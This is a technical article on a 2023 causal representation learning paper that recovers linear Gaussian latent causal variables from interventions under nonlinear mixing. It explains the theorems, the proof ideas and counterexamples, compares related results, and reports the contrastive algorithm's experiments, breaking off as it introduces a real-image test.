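# Pradeep Ravikumar on learning linear causal representations from interventions under nonlinear mixing

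## The problem: recovering hidden causes from mixed data

In 2023 Pradeep Ravikumar, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and five co-authors proved that a learner can recover hidden causal variables from data in which an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. The guarantee holds if the hidden variables depend on one another linearly, with Gaussian noise, and if the data include at least one experiment on each of them.

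*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) gives the proof. Simon Buchholz, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Goutham Rajendran, of Carnegie Mellon, contributed equally as first authors. Their co-authors are Elan Rosenfeld (Carnegie Mellon), Bryon Aragam (University of Chicago), Bernhard Schölkopf (Max Planck) and, listed last, Ravikumar. Buchholz and colleagues presented the work in a talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, on 12 December 2023.

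The paper belongs to causal representation learning, a field that looks for the quantities behind raw data and the causal relations among them. In their talk slides, Buchholz and colleagues use images as the example. The position, type and size of the objects in a scene are latent variables, which shape the data but are not observed. Together they form a vector Z. An unknown function f, called the mixing function, turns Z into an image X = f(Z). A single pixel may depend on many latent variables. The task is to recover both f and Z from X, without any labels for the latent variables.

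Whether the hidden causes can be recovered depends on identifiability. A model is strictly identifiable when no two settings of its parameters produce the same data distribution. Strict identifiability is unattainable here, since images alone can't determine whether position or size is listed first, or whether the unit is centimetres or inches. Researchers therefore usually require only that all models that fit the data agree up to stated harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that when this requirement isn't met, different training runs may end with very different parameters, which makes training unpredictable and replication difficult.

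### Why one dataset is not enough

Two independent latent variables Z = (Z₁, Z₂), each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, have a joint density proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin, so its contours are circles. Suppose a map h rotates each point about the origin by an angle θ(r) that depends on r, sending (r, φ) to (r, φ + θ(r)) in polar coordinates. The map preserves distances from the origin, and the angle on each circle is uniform both before and after the rotation. Therefore, h(Z) has exactly the same distribution as Z.

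The coordinates, however, are now scrambled. Let θ(r) be 90 degrees times r². Points at radius 2 make a full turn, so their first coordinate is unchanged. Points at radius 1 make a quarter turn, so their new first coordinate is the old second coordinate with its sign flipped.

The twist is invertible, so a rival model can include its inverse in the mixing function. If Z̃ = h(Z) and f̃ = f ∘ h⁻¹ (which first undoes the twist, then applies f), then f̃(Z̃) = f(Z) = X. The rival has standard Gaussian latent variables and fits the data perfectly, and there is such a rival for every smooth choice of θ. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, explain that, in general, any map that mixes the coordinates while leaving the latent distribution unchanged yields a spurious solution.

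The problem also arises with non-Gaussian latent variables, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows with a standard argument. Applying each variable's own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, and then applying the inverse of the Gaussian one makes it Gaussian. The variables can then be rotated as before.

Collecting more data under the same condition doesn't help, because the rival model would fit that data too. *DSReg* (2026) describes the same obstacle for ordinary rotations of a Gaussian, which no criterion based only on the distribution of the representation can detect. The 2023 paper gets the missing information from interventions. If an experiment quadruples the variance of the first latent variable, the contours of the new latent distribution are ellipses. A twist that varies with the radius bends these ellipses into spiral shapes, which no Gaussian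 has, so the rival that fitted the first dataset fails on the second. Other rivals still fit the data after a single experiment, which is why the number of experiments matters so much in this literature.

### The model

Buchholz and colleagues assume that the d latent variables obey

Z = AZ + D^(1/2) ε, with ε ~ N(0, Id).

The matrix A holds the causal links. Its entry A_ji is the weight of variable i in the equation for variable j, or zero if i has no link to j. The links cannot form a cycle. D is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and Id is the identity matrix.

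The matrix B = D^(−1/2)(Id − A) combines A and D. Moving AZ to the left-hand side and dividing by the noise scale turns the model into BZ = ε, so each row of B gives the noise of one variable in terms of the latent variables. Suppose Z₁ = ε₁ and Z₂ = 0.8 Z₁ + 0.5 ε₂. Then the rows of B are (1, 0) and (−1.6, 2), and the second row gives 2Z₂ − 1.6Z₁ = ε₂. B determines both A and D, because A has zeros on its diagonal, so the diagonal of B gives the noise scales, and A follows from those. B also gives the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, as Θ = BᵀB. The proofs mainly use Θ.

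The conditions on f are much looser. It must be injective, so that no two settings of Z produce the same X, since otherwise no method could tell those settings apart. It must be differentiable, so that a density on Z translates into a density on X, and it must embed the latent space in an observed space of at least as many dimensions. Independent measurement noise added to f(Z) is also allowed, because a standard deconvolution step can remove it first.

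A Gaussian with linear links can underlie data as complex as photographs because f can supply the complexity. In one dimension, applying a standard Gaussian variable's own cumulative distribution function to it gives a uniform variable, which a second function can then transform to have any distribution. For many dimensions, Kivva and colleagues cite results showing that f(Z) can approximate any distribution if f is a large enough neural network, even if f has to be invertible.

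That defence covers only one distribution at a time. The 2023 paper uses several environments, each a dataset collected under one condition, and assumes the same f for all of them. Any difference between environments must then come from a change in one linear Gaussian equation, and making f more flexible cannot guarantee this. Buchholz and colleagues call the latent model "certainly restrictive" but defend it as a reasonable approximation in many settings.

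### Interventions, and what the learner knows

An intervention changes the equation of one latent variable, its target, and leaves the other equations alone. If variable t is the target in environment i, its new equation is

Z_t = (A^(i) Z)_t + (D^(i)_tt)^(1/2) (ε_t + η^(i)),

where η^(i) shifts the mean of the noise. Links from the target's parents (the variables that enter its equation directly) may change weight or vanish, but new links may not appear. The change carries over to variables downstream of the target and to no others. With Z₂ = 0.8 Z₁ + 0.5 ε₂ as the starting point, the types look like this:

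| Intervention on Z₂ | New equation | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Z₂ = 1.5 ε₂ | No link to Z₁; fresh noise |
| Imperfect | Z₂ = 0.3 Z₁ + 0.5 ε₂ | Weaker link to Z₁ |
| Shift | Z₂ = 0.8 Z₁ + 0.5 (ε₂ + 2) | Mean higher by 1 |
| Pure noise | Z₂ = 0.8 Z₁ + 1.5 ε₂ | Same link, larger noise |

The types overlap. A shift can accompany a perfect or an imperfect intervention. A shift alone, on a variable with parents, is a pure-noise intervention, and all pure-noise interventions are imperfect. The table and the 2023 theorems both exclude the do-intervention from causality textbooks, which fixes the target at a constant, as in Z₂ = 3.

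The learner receives one dataset labelled as observational, with no intervention, and one dataset per intervention. Each latent variable is the target of at least one intervention. The learner is told which dataset each sample came from, but not which variable each intervention targets or whether two interventions target the same one. The causal graph and d are also unknown.

It also gets no paired samples, which are observations of the same object before and after an intervention. Pairs would make the problem easier, and several earlier methods rely on them, but they are often unavailable in biology. Sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so nobody can treat it afterwards and sequence it again.

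### Earlier results

The closest predecessor, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022), solves the same problem for linear mixing. It assumes X = GZ for an unknown matrix G and shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. A small example from the paper shows why fewer may not be enough. Suppose X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. In one reading, ε₁ and ε₂ are the latent variables, with no causal link between them. In another, Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, with X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. Both readings give the same X₁ and X₂ because the different mixing compensates for the causal link. An experiment that shrinks the variance of ε₂ also has the same effect under both readings. Only an intervention on Z₁, the effect in the supposed link, can distinguish them.

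In the intended application, cell biology, Z is the internal state of a cell and each environment is exposure to a different small molecule. The single-target assumption then means that each molecule disturbs one cellular mechanism. Squires and colleagues don't expect this of all molecules and suggest filtering for the selective ones. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) have since relaxed this requirement for linear mixing. They need only a logarithmic number of interventions, each of which may have several unknown targets.

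Another 2022 paper, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* by Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, combines polynomial mixing with do-interventions and assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the latent variables. Its argument has two steps. Suppose the true and learned mixing functions are both quadratic in a single latent variable z. Then the learned variable ẑ and its square must both be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z, up to a constant. The second step uses the intervention. Fixing one latent variable should hold one learned coordinate constant too. A linear function that stays constant while all the other latent variables vary can depend only on the fixed one.

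The polynomial result requires the data to have at least as many dimensions as the polynomial has terms, unless the polynomial is sparse. With ten latent variables and degree five, the polynomial already has 3,003 terms. For general smooth mixing, Ahuja and colleagues obtain only approximate recovery, and they need many do-interventions on each latent variable.

Buchholz and colleagues explain that the polynomial result doesn't cover general mixing for practical purposes, even though polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Polynomials approximate the spurious solutions just as well as the true one, so two very different polynomials can fit almost equally well. Choosing the polynomial of lower degree would be correct only if the true mixing is simpler than every rival, which is hard to verify. Their own theorem restricts Z instead of f, so neither result contains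 the other. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) groups both with a further 2023 result, by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, that also drops the linear Gaussian assumption on Z.

Ravikumar had studied latent variables in two earlier lines of work. In one, he, Bohdan Kivva, Rajendran and Aragam studied what a learner can recover without interventions. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) treats discrete latent variables. Each combination of latent values produces its own component in the data, so counting components reveals structure. An observed variable that depends on one binary latent variable shows two components, and one that depends on two shows four. The method needs every latent variable to influence a different set of observed variables, which rules out the case where every latent variable influences every pixel.

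The group's 2022 paper on deep generative models removes that condition. Its latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, and f is piecewise affine, like a network built from ReLU units. Under a further condition on f, observational data then determine the model up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The radius-dependent twist is not a counterexample here, because composing it with a piecewise affine function gives a function that is no longer piecewise affine. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the 2022 paper, the polynomial result and the 2023 theorem all first determine the model up to linear maps, then resolve the rest. The 2023 theorem drops the restriction on f but requires interventions instead.

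The other direction concerned how many environments a learner needs. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study classifiers that should use only invariant features, those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Their data mix these with d_e environmental features, whose distribution varies. If the mixing function f is linear and there are more than d_e environments, the training method they analyse finds the right classifier, barring degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer, the method can do better on its own objective by using the environmental features, because some combination of them has the same best classifier weight in every training environment and so appears invariant.

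When f is nonlinear, even this many environments are not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the right one on nearly all the training data but fails to match it in environments that differ enough from those in training. They close by asking what the correct formulation would be when the observations are complex nonlinear functions of latent variables. The 2023 paper, whose authors include both Rosenfeld and Ravikumar, answers a related question about recovering the latent variables themselves. In it, Buchholz and colleagues argue that the requirement of one environment per environmental dimension resembles that of one intervention per latent variable because invariant prediction began as a way to infer causes from interventions.

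## What the theorems say and why they hold

Buchholz and colleagues prove three theorems, and most of the new work is in the one they number last. Each theorem assumes at least one intervention on every latent variable and compares the true model with a rival, meaning any model that meets the same assumptions and gives X the same distribution in every environment.

Theorem 3 guarantees that a rival model has latent variables Z̃ = TZ and mixing function f̃ = f ∘ T⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T, which is the same in all environments. This rules out nonlinear scrambling such as the twist, but a recovered variable may still be a linear combination such as Z₁ + 3Z₂.

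If all the interventions are perfect, Theorem 1 also rules out blending, so T can only reorder and rescale. Up to those changes, the learner recovers the latent variables, the target of each intervention, the link weights and the causal graph. It recovers the mean shifts η exactly, because they are in units of the noise's standard deviation.

Theorem 2 allows imperfect interventions, as long as none of them is pure-noise, but it guarantees much less. The learner recovers only the targets and the ancestor order, that is, which variables are upstream of which. For example, let Z₂ = Z₁ + ε₂ and Z₃ = Z₂ + ε₃, and let the intervention on Z₃ halve its link to Z₂. A rival model can keep Z₁ and Z₂ but replace Z₃ with Z̃₃ = Z₃ + Z₁. Then Z̃₃ = Z₂ + Z₁ + ε₃, which includes a direct link from Z₁ that the true graph lacks. Under the intervention this becomes 0.5 Z₂ + Z₁ + ε₃, which is also an allowed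 imperfect intervention. The two graphs differ but have the same ancestor order. A perfect intervention on Z₃ would have ruled out the rival model, because it should leave the third variable with no parents, but Z̃₃ would still depend on Z₁.

### Cancelling the mixing function

If a rival fits the data, the map h = f̃⁻¹ ∘ f turns the true latent variables into the rival's in every environment. The densities then satisfy

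p^(i)(z) = p̃^(i)(h(z)) · |det J_h(z)|,

where J_h, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Its determinant measures how much h stretches space near z. That stretching is the awkward part of the problem, since h could be almost anything. But it is the same in every environment, so it disappears when one takes logarithms and subtracts the observational equation from the interventional one. A Gaussian log-density is quadratic, so what remains (leaving out mean shifts) is

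zᵀ(Θ^(i) − Θ^(0))z = h(z)ᵀ(Θ̃^(i) − Θ̃^(0))h(z) + constant.

The left side is the log-odds between the two environments, up to a factor and a constant. The paper's learning algorithm also uses these log-odds as its training target.

The matrices in this equation are very simple. Since Θ = BᵀB, the precision matrix is a sum of terms b bᵀ, one for each row b of B (written as a column). An intervention on a single variable changes a single row, and all the other terms cancel:

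Θ^(i) − Θ^(0) = r rᵀ − s sᵀ,

where s is the target's row before the intervention and r is the row afterwards. The difference has rank at most 2. If the target has no parents, r and s each have one nonzero entry, in the same place, and the rank is 1. Squires and colleagues had already built their proof for linear mixing on this identity. They read the causal order off the row spans of the precision matrices of X, which is no longer possible once f is nonlinear. Buchholz and colleagues instead apply the identity to the log-densities, where it survives any f.

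### From squares to straight lines

A lemma about squares forces h to be linear. If g is a continuous function from d-dimensional space onto the whole real line, and g(z)² = zᵀQz + α for some symmetric matrix Q and constant α, then g is linear.

Since g² takes every value from 0 upwards and no negative ones, Q can't have a negative eigenvalue, and α must be 0. Now suppose Q has rank 2 or more, and consider the points where zᵀQz equals some positive number c. They form an ellipse in the plane, and an ellipsoid or a cylinder over one in higher dimensions, so the set is connected. At each of these points g is either √c or −√c, and because g is continuous, it must have the same value at all of them. But g takes both values somewhere, and it can take them only on this set, which is a contradiction. So Q has rank 1, and the set is a pair of parallel planes, with g = √c on one and −√c on the other.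 Therefore g(z) = v·z for some vector v, since the alternative, |v·z|, never changes sign.

A two-variable example shows the lemma at work. Let Z₁ = ε₁ and Z₂ = Z₁ + ε₂, with unit noise. The rows of B are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so Θ^(0) = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. Take two perfect interventions, each of which gives its target fresh noise with variance 1/4:

| Target | Row before (s) | Row after (r) | Θ^(i) − Θ^(0) | Rank |
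|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | [[3, 0], [0, 0]] | 1 |
| Z₂ | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | [[−1, 1], [1, 3]] | 2 |

The corresponding quadratic forms are 3z₁² and −z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + 3z₂².

Any rival must also have a variable without parents, and one of the two environments must target it. In that environment, the right side of the key equation is a multiple of a single squared coordinate plus a constant, so it can't be unbounded both above and below. The form for the intervention on Z₂ is unbounded in both directions, since it equals −t² at the point (t, 0) and 3t² at (0, t). The intervention on Z₁ must therefore target the rival's parentless variable, Z̃₁ = h₁(Z). The equation then makes h₁² equal to a multiple of z₁² plus a constant, and by the lemma h₁ = a z₁ for some number a. The rival's other variable must have a parent, which also fixes the direction of the link.

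In the environment that targets Z₂, the right side is a quadratic expression in h₁ and h₂. Completing the square turns it into a multiple of (h₂ + k h₁)², for some k, plus a multiple of h₁². Since h₁² is already a quadratic form in z, it can move to the left side. The lemma then implies that h₂ + k h₁ is linear, so h₂ = p z₁ + q z₂. Theorem 3 stops here. Theorem 1 also assumes that the intervention is perfect, so Z₁ and Z₂ are independent in this environment, and the rival's two variables must be independent too. The covariance of aZ₁ and pZ₁ + qZ₂ is ap times the variance of Z₁, so p = 0 and the rival's variables are just Z₁ and Z₂ rescaled.

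For d variables, the proof is by induction along the rival's causal order. Suppose h₁, …, h_k are known to be linear. The equation for the environment that targets the rival's next variable involves only that variable and earlier ones, because parents come first in the order. If the rival's intervention changes the noise variance, completing the square and applying the lemma works as before. If it changes only link weights, the squared term vanishes, and the new coordinate times a linear function equals a quadratic function. A separate lemma shows that the coordinate must then be linear. In the remaining case, a pure mean shift, the equation itself is linear.

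Theorem 3 reduces the problem to finding an unknown matrix T, which can be done using the theorem of Squires and colleagues for linear mixing. The learner first identifies the variables without parents by their rank-1 differences. Two interventions on the same parentless variable also differ by a matrix of rank 1, whereas interventions on different ones differ by a matrix of rank 2, so the learner can tell which interventions share a target. The learner then sets those variables aside and repeats the search. Because the linear theorem doesn't cover mean shifts, Buchholz and colleagues first replace each environment that differs only by a shift with a centred Gaussian of larger variance, which the theorem can handle as a change in noise.

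### Where each assumption is needed

Buchholz and colleagues test their assumptions with counterexamples, which makes it unusually clear what each one contributes.

**Number of interventions.** Theorems 1 and 2 need d interventions in the worst case, because linear mixing already does. If the example above had no intervention on Z₂, p would not have to be zero. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) cites the general result that full recovery is impossible whenever a variable with a parent has no intervention. But fewer interventions can sometimes reveal the graph. Squires and colleagues point out that intervening only on the effect in a two-variable model is enough, because the difference has rank 2. Their preliminary computations suggest that this intervention doesn't determine the parameters.

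Theorem 3 fails with d − 2 interventions. The twist is a counterexample for two variables, where d − 2 means no interventions. Buchholz and colleagues leave open whether d − 1 are enough. They construct a nonlinear alternative for two Gaussian environments in the plane when one covariance matrix exceeds the other in every direction. After a suitable change of coordinates, the log-odds is constant on circles, and the alternative moves points around these circles at speeds that preserve both densities. But an intervention on one variable can't create such a pair of environments, since r rᵀ − s sᵀ is never positive in the directions perpendicular to r. Buchholz and colleagues take this as weak evidence that d − 1 might suffice.

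The worked example supports the same conclusion. The intervention on Z₁ alone makes some linear combination of the rival's coordinates a multiple of Z₁. So h maps each line of constant z₁ to a straight line, and it must map one Gaussian to another along that line. The only continuous, invertible maps that do this are linear up to a constant, which makes h linear. This argument covers only one case with two variables, and no later paper appears to have settled the general question.

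If every intervention is a pure-noise intervention, which changes only the noise, any acyclic graph fits the data. A rival model can use the noise variables as its latent variables, and its mixing function makes up for the missing links, as in the linear example of Squires and colleagues. This is possible because r is then a multiple of s, so the difference has rank 1 (or 0 for a pure shift) even when the target has parents. Theorem 3 still holds because it does not use the true model's graph to tell causes from effects.

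Interventions that set a variable to a constant are not enough to identify the latent variables under nonlinear mixing. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let two experiments set Z₁ = 0 and Z₂ = 0. All the interventional data then lie on the two axes. An alternative representation can match the true one in a strip around the axes but rearrange the points inside one quadrant in a way that preserves the Gaussian density, and no dataset can distinguish the two. This can't happen with linear mixing, because a linear map that fixes every point on both axes fixes the whole plane. The result is slightly surprising, since setting a variable to a constant looks like the strongest experiment one could run. However, the proof needs an intervention to produce a density that can be compared with the observational one at every point, and these interventions don't.

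**Gaussian noise.** In the last counterexample, the noise is uniform on [−1, 1], and perfect interventions widen it to [−3, 3]. The true variables have no link, but another model with a link from Z̃₁ to Z̃₂ also fits all three environments. Its map h is the shear (z₁, z₁ + z₂) where |z₂| ≤ 1, and a nonlinear, area-preserving adjustment elsewhere. This model has the wrong graph, and its variables are not a linear function of the true ones. Uniform densities are flat, so comparing them reveals only the edges of regions, not the curvature the lemma uses. Buchholz and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to some other noise distributions, perhaps exponential families, but conjecture that positive density everywhere would not be enough alone.

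### What other theorems ask for instead

The linear Gaussian model is the most obvious assumption to drop, and Buchholz and colleagues' warm-up theorem suggests what could replace it. If each variable is the known target of two different perfect interventions, the log-odds of both contain the same term in s. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves only a multiple of z_k² on one side and of h_k² on the other. This shows, without induction, that each coordinate of h is a multiple of the true one.

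This argument hardly depends on Gaussians. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) made it at about the same time for arbitrary smooth causal models and mixing functions. The ratio of the densities under two perfect interventions on one variable depends only on that variable. If the ratio is strictly increasing or decreasing, the matching coordinate in any rival representation can also depend only on that variable. The result requires two interventions per variable, and the learner must know d and which datasets share a target, though not what the target is. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one perfect intervention on each, plus observational data and a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences between the distributions.

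In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) remove the need to know the pairing. They work with scores, the gradients of log-densities. Between two perfect interventions on the same variable, the latent score changes in only one coordinate, so their algorithm looks for the encoder that makes score changes as sparse as possible. They also drop faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects along different paths never cancel exactly. As a side result, they show that a learner can predict the effect of unseen combinations of single-variable interventions from the scores of the observed data, without recovering the latent variables.

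Both nonparametric results recover each variable only up to an invertible nonlinear rescaling, so a learner can't tell how much an intervention will change a variable in its original units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that this rescaling doesn't affect an information-theoretic measure of the strength of each causal link. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to this whole family of theorems, including the 2023 one. It argues that identifiability doesn't by itself imply that a representation is valid for reasoning about interventions, and that calling one of several equivalent representations the true one is arbitrary. Validity does carry over between equivalent representations when each intervention acts on a single latent variable. The theorems assume this, and an experimenter would have to justify it.

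Some theorems don't require each intervention to target a single variable. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) let each experiment hold several variables constant and allow a nonlinear latent model. A fixed variable has zero variance, while mixing generally spreads variance over all coordinates, so they search for the representation with the most zero variances. If the experimenter can choose the targets, as few as 2⌈log d⌉ environments suffice. However, both this result and the 2026 result of Lee and colleagues on unknown multiple targets require linear mixing.

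Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, come closest to combining general assumptions with full recovery. They allow general mixing and imperfect interventions on several unknown targets, and still recover the full graph, though each latent variable may remain mixed with those of its parents that are also parents of all its children. Their theorem needs many environments, at least 14 for a chain of three variables, compared with four for Theorem 1. It also relies on third derivatives of the latent log-density, which are all zero for a linear Gaussian model, so the causal mechanisms can't be linear in every environment. Their result therefore doesn't supersede the 2023 theorem, which assumes a linear Gaussian model.

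| Result | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | General | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per variable, pairing known |
| Varici and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per variable, pairing unknown |
| Bing and colleagues | Linear | Nonlinear allowed | Several variables fixed at once |
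| Ng and colleagues | General | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Many environments, any targets |

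## The learning algorithm and how it has performed

The theorems give conditions under which the hidden variables can be recovered, but not a method for computing them. To compute them, Buchholz and colleagues use contrastive learning, in which they train a neural network to tell which of two environments a sample came from. Several of these researchers, including Ravikumar, later adapted the method to concepts in foundation models.

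### From a classifier to a causal graph

For each intervention i, the algorithm trains a classifier on a mixture of samples, half observational and half from environment i, to estimate the probability that a sample came from the intervention. With unlimited data, the best possible estimate is p^(i)(x) / (p^(i)(x) + p^(0)(x)). Its log-odds are exactly those used in the proofs, so the classifier learns them without estimating either density.

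An ordinary classifier could learn the log-odds without revealing the latent variables. Buchholz and colleagues prevent this by giving the last layer the form that the log-odds must have. Under a perfect intervention on variable t, the log-odds of an observation x = f(z) are

c − ½λ²z_t² + ηλz_t + ½⟨z, s⟩².

Here λ is one over the target's new noise scale, η is the mean shift, s is the target's old row of B, and c is a constant. The brackets ⟨z, s⟩ stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier for environment i computes

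g_i(x) = α_i − β_i h_t(x)² + γ_i h_t(x) + ⟨h(x), w^(i)⟩²,

where h is a neural network that turns an observation into d numbers. All the classifiers share h, because the mixing function is the same in every environment, but each has its own α, β, γ and w. If training succeeds, h(x) gives the latent variables up to order and scale, and w^(i) is proportional to s.

In the two-variable example, Z₂ = Z₁ + ε₂, and the intervention on Z₂ replaces this with fresh noise of variance 1/4. If the intervention also shifts the noise by η = 1, the log-odds are c − 2z₂² + 2z₂ + ½(z₂ − z₁)². The classifier matches them with β = 2, γ = 2 and w = (−0.71, 0.71). The first entry of w is nonzero, which shows that there is a link from Z₁ to Z₂, and the ratio of the two entries gives the link's weight, 1.

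The vectors w form the rows of a matrix W, whose off-diagonal entries describe the whole graph. So far, nothing stops these entries from forming a cycle. Buchholz and colleagues therefore add a penalty called NOTEARS, which Ravikumar and Aragam had introduced with Xun Zheng and Eric Xing in 2018 for causal graphs over observed variables:

tr exp(W₀∘W₀) − d.

W₀ is W with its diagonal set to zero, and W₀∘W₀ squares each entry. The matrix exponential is a weighted sum of the powers of W₀∘W₀. A diagonal entry of the k-th power is positive exactly when a path of k links leads from that variable back to itself. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal, and subtracting d removes the contribution of the zeroth power. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With two variables and weights a and b in opposite directions, the penalty is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b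 is zero.

Because the penalty is smooth, gradient descent can learn the graph and the network together. The interventional datasets come in arbitrary order, and their positions in the causal order are unknown. This rules out the simpler approach of fixing a causal order in advance and allowing only links that respect it.

A second penalty, the l1 norm, adds up the absolute values of the entries of W₀ and so favours graphs with few links. The full loss is the sum of the classification losses and the two weighted penalties.

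The argument that minimising this loss recovers the true model assumes a network of unlimited capacity, a large weight on the cycle penalty, a small weight on the l1 penalty, and learned latent variables h(X) that are Gaussian. The experiments instead used weights of 10⁻⁵ on the cycle penalty and 10⁻⁴ on the l1 penalty, and no term in the loss makes h(X) Gaussian.

### Results on simulated data

The main experiments use random causal graphs with 5 or 10 latent variables and an average of up to two links per variable. A randomly initialised network with three hidden layers mixes the latent variables into 20 or 100 observed variables. Each environment has 10,000 samples, and each intervention shifts the mean of its target by one to two standard deviations of the noise.

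A second set of experiments uses small rendered images of balls, with 25,000 images per intervention. The latent variables are the balls' coordinates, two per ball. Both sets of experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct the data, as a baseline. The table gives the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the true and recovered latent variables, and the number of errors in the graph, where a link in the wrong direction counts as two errors.

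| Data | Latent variables | MCC, contrastive | MCC, VAE | Graph errors, contrastive | Links in true graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 20 observed | 5 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Network, 100 observed | 5 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Network, 20 observed | 10 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 18.6 |
| Network, 100 observed | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Images, 2 balls | 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 6 |
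| Images, 5 balls | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Images, 10 balls | 20 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

These results are strong, but the VAE is a weak baseline. A standard VAE doesn't use the environment labels, and the twist example shows that data without them isn't enough to identify the latent variables. The algorithm of Squires and colleagues does use interventions, but it assumes linear mixing, and its MCC was between 0.17 and 0.44 on the data mixed by a neural network.

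The set-up also made the task easier than the theorems require. Each latent variable was the target of exactly one intervention, which gave the learner d and identified which environments had different targets. To turn W into a graph, Buchholz and colleagues kept as many links as they expected the true graph to have. With 4 or 5 latent variables, the graphs contained every possible link, so the only structure left to learn was the direction of each link.

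In simulated causal models, variances tend to grow from causes to effects, so an algorithm that just sorts variables by variance may recover the causal order well. On a scale where 0.5 means that the variances carry little information about the order and 1 means that they reveal it, the simulated latent variables scored about 0.92. The learner doesn't observe the scale of the latent variables, but Buchholz and colleagues repeated the experiment with standardised ones as a precaution. They call the results roughly similar. That is fair for the latent variables, where MCC stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, but less so for the graph. With 10 latent variables and 20 observed ones, the number of graph errors rose from 3.6 to 9.6.

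The method tolerates some departure from Gaussian noise. In the setting with 5 latent variables and 20 observed ones, MCC was 0.97 with Gaussian noise, 0.96 with uniform, 0.94 with Gumbel, 0.93 with Laplace and 0.89 with exponential. Graph errors rose from 1.8 with Gaussian noise to between 3.0 and 3.8 with the other types. The result for uniform noise is compatible with the uniform-noise counterexample in the theory, which shows only that a wrong model can fit equally well in a particular case. Training need not find such a model.

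Several attempts to improve the method failed. Larger networks were harder to train and no more accurate. Adding an autoencoder to the contrastive method made the recovered latent variables slightly worse and the graph much worse. On images, the network often overfitted when it had fewer samples, even when Buchholz and colleagues built it on a pre-trained image model with frozen layers.

### Failure without mean shifts

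The method breaks down when interventions change only the variance of their targets. Buchholz and colleagues found this when they repeated the linear test of Squires and colleagues, which has 5 latent variables, 10 observed ones, 50,000 samples and no mean shifts. MCC was 0.05 with a neural network for h and 0.90 with a linear function, which was better than the older algorithm's 0.83.

The network had recovered roughly |Z| instead of Z. For a symmetric distribution, the correlation between the two is zero, which explains the very low score. The graph estimate was less affected, and even the version with an MCC of 0.05 recovered the graph more accurately than the older algorithm did.

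The problem can be seen with a single latent variable z, whose log-odds have the form a(z − b)² + c. When there is no shift, b = 0, so z and −z give the same log-odds and the loss has two equally good minima for each observation. The network can output the positive one everywhere, which gives |z|. The linear version succeeded because a linear function can't do this.

With several linked variables, the term ⟨h, w⟩² contains products such as h₁h₂, whose signs matter. Replacing every variable with its absolute value therefore gives a worse fit than the true variables, but gradient descent can still get stuck at that solution. Buchholz and colleagues attribute this to their classifier's quadratic last layer. Most classifiers instead end in a linear layer, for which the loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum once the features are fixed.

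The theorem still holds, because it compares only models with Gaussian latent variables, and |Z| is not Gaussian. But the loss has no term that would exclude |Z|. For an isolated variable, |Z| achieves exactly the same classification loss as Z, so better optimisation alone wouldn't help.

Mean shifts probably help because they move the axis of symmetry from 0 to b. Two estimates, z and 2b − z, still fit each observation. But if b is far from the centre of the data, nearly all the true values lie on one side of it, and the network can keep its estimates on that side. With shifts of one noise standard deviation, recovery was almost perfect. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that the |Z| pattern could be a starting point for a better algorithm, but it appears that no one has published a fix.

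### Real images

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, ran the first known test of the algorithm on physical data. They used a light tunnel, a chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values.

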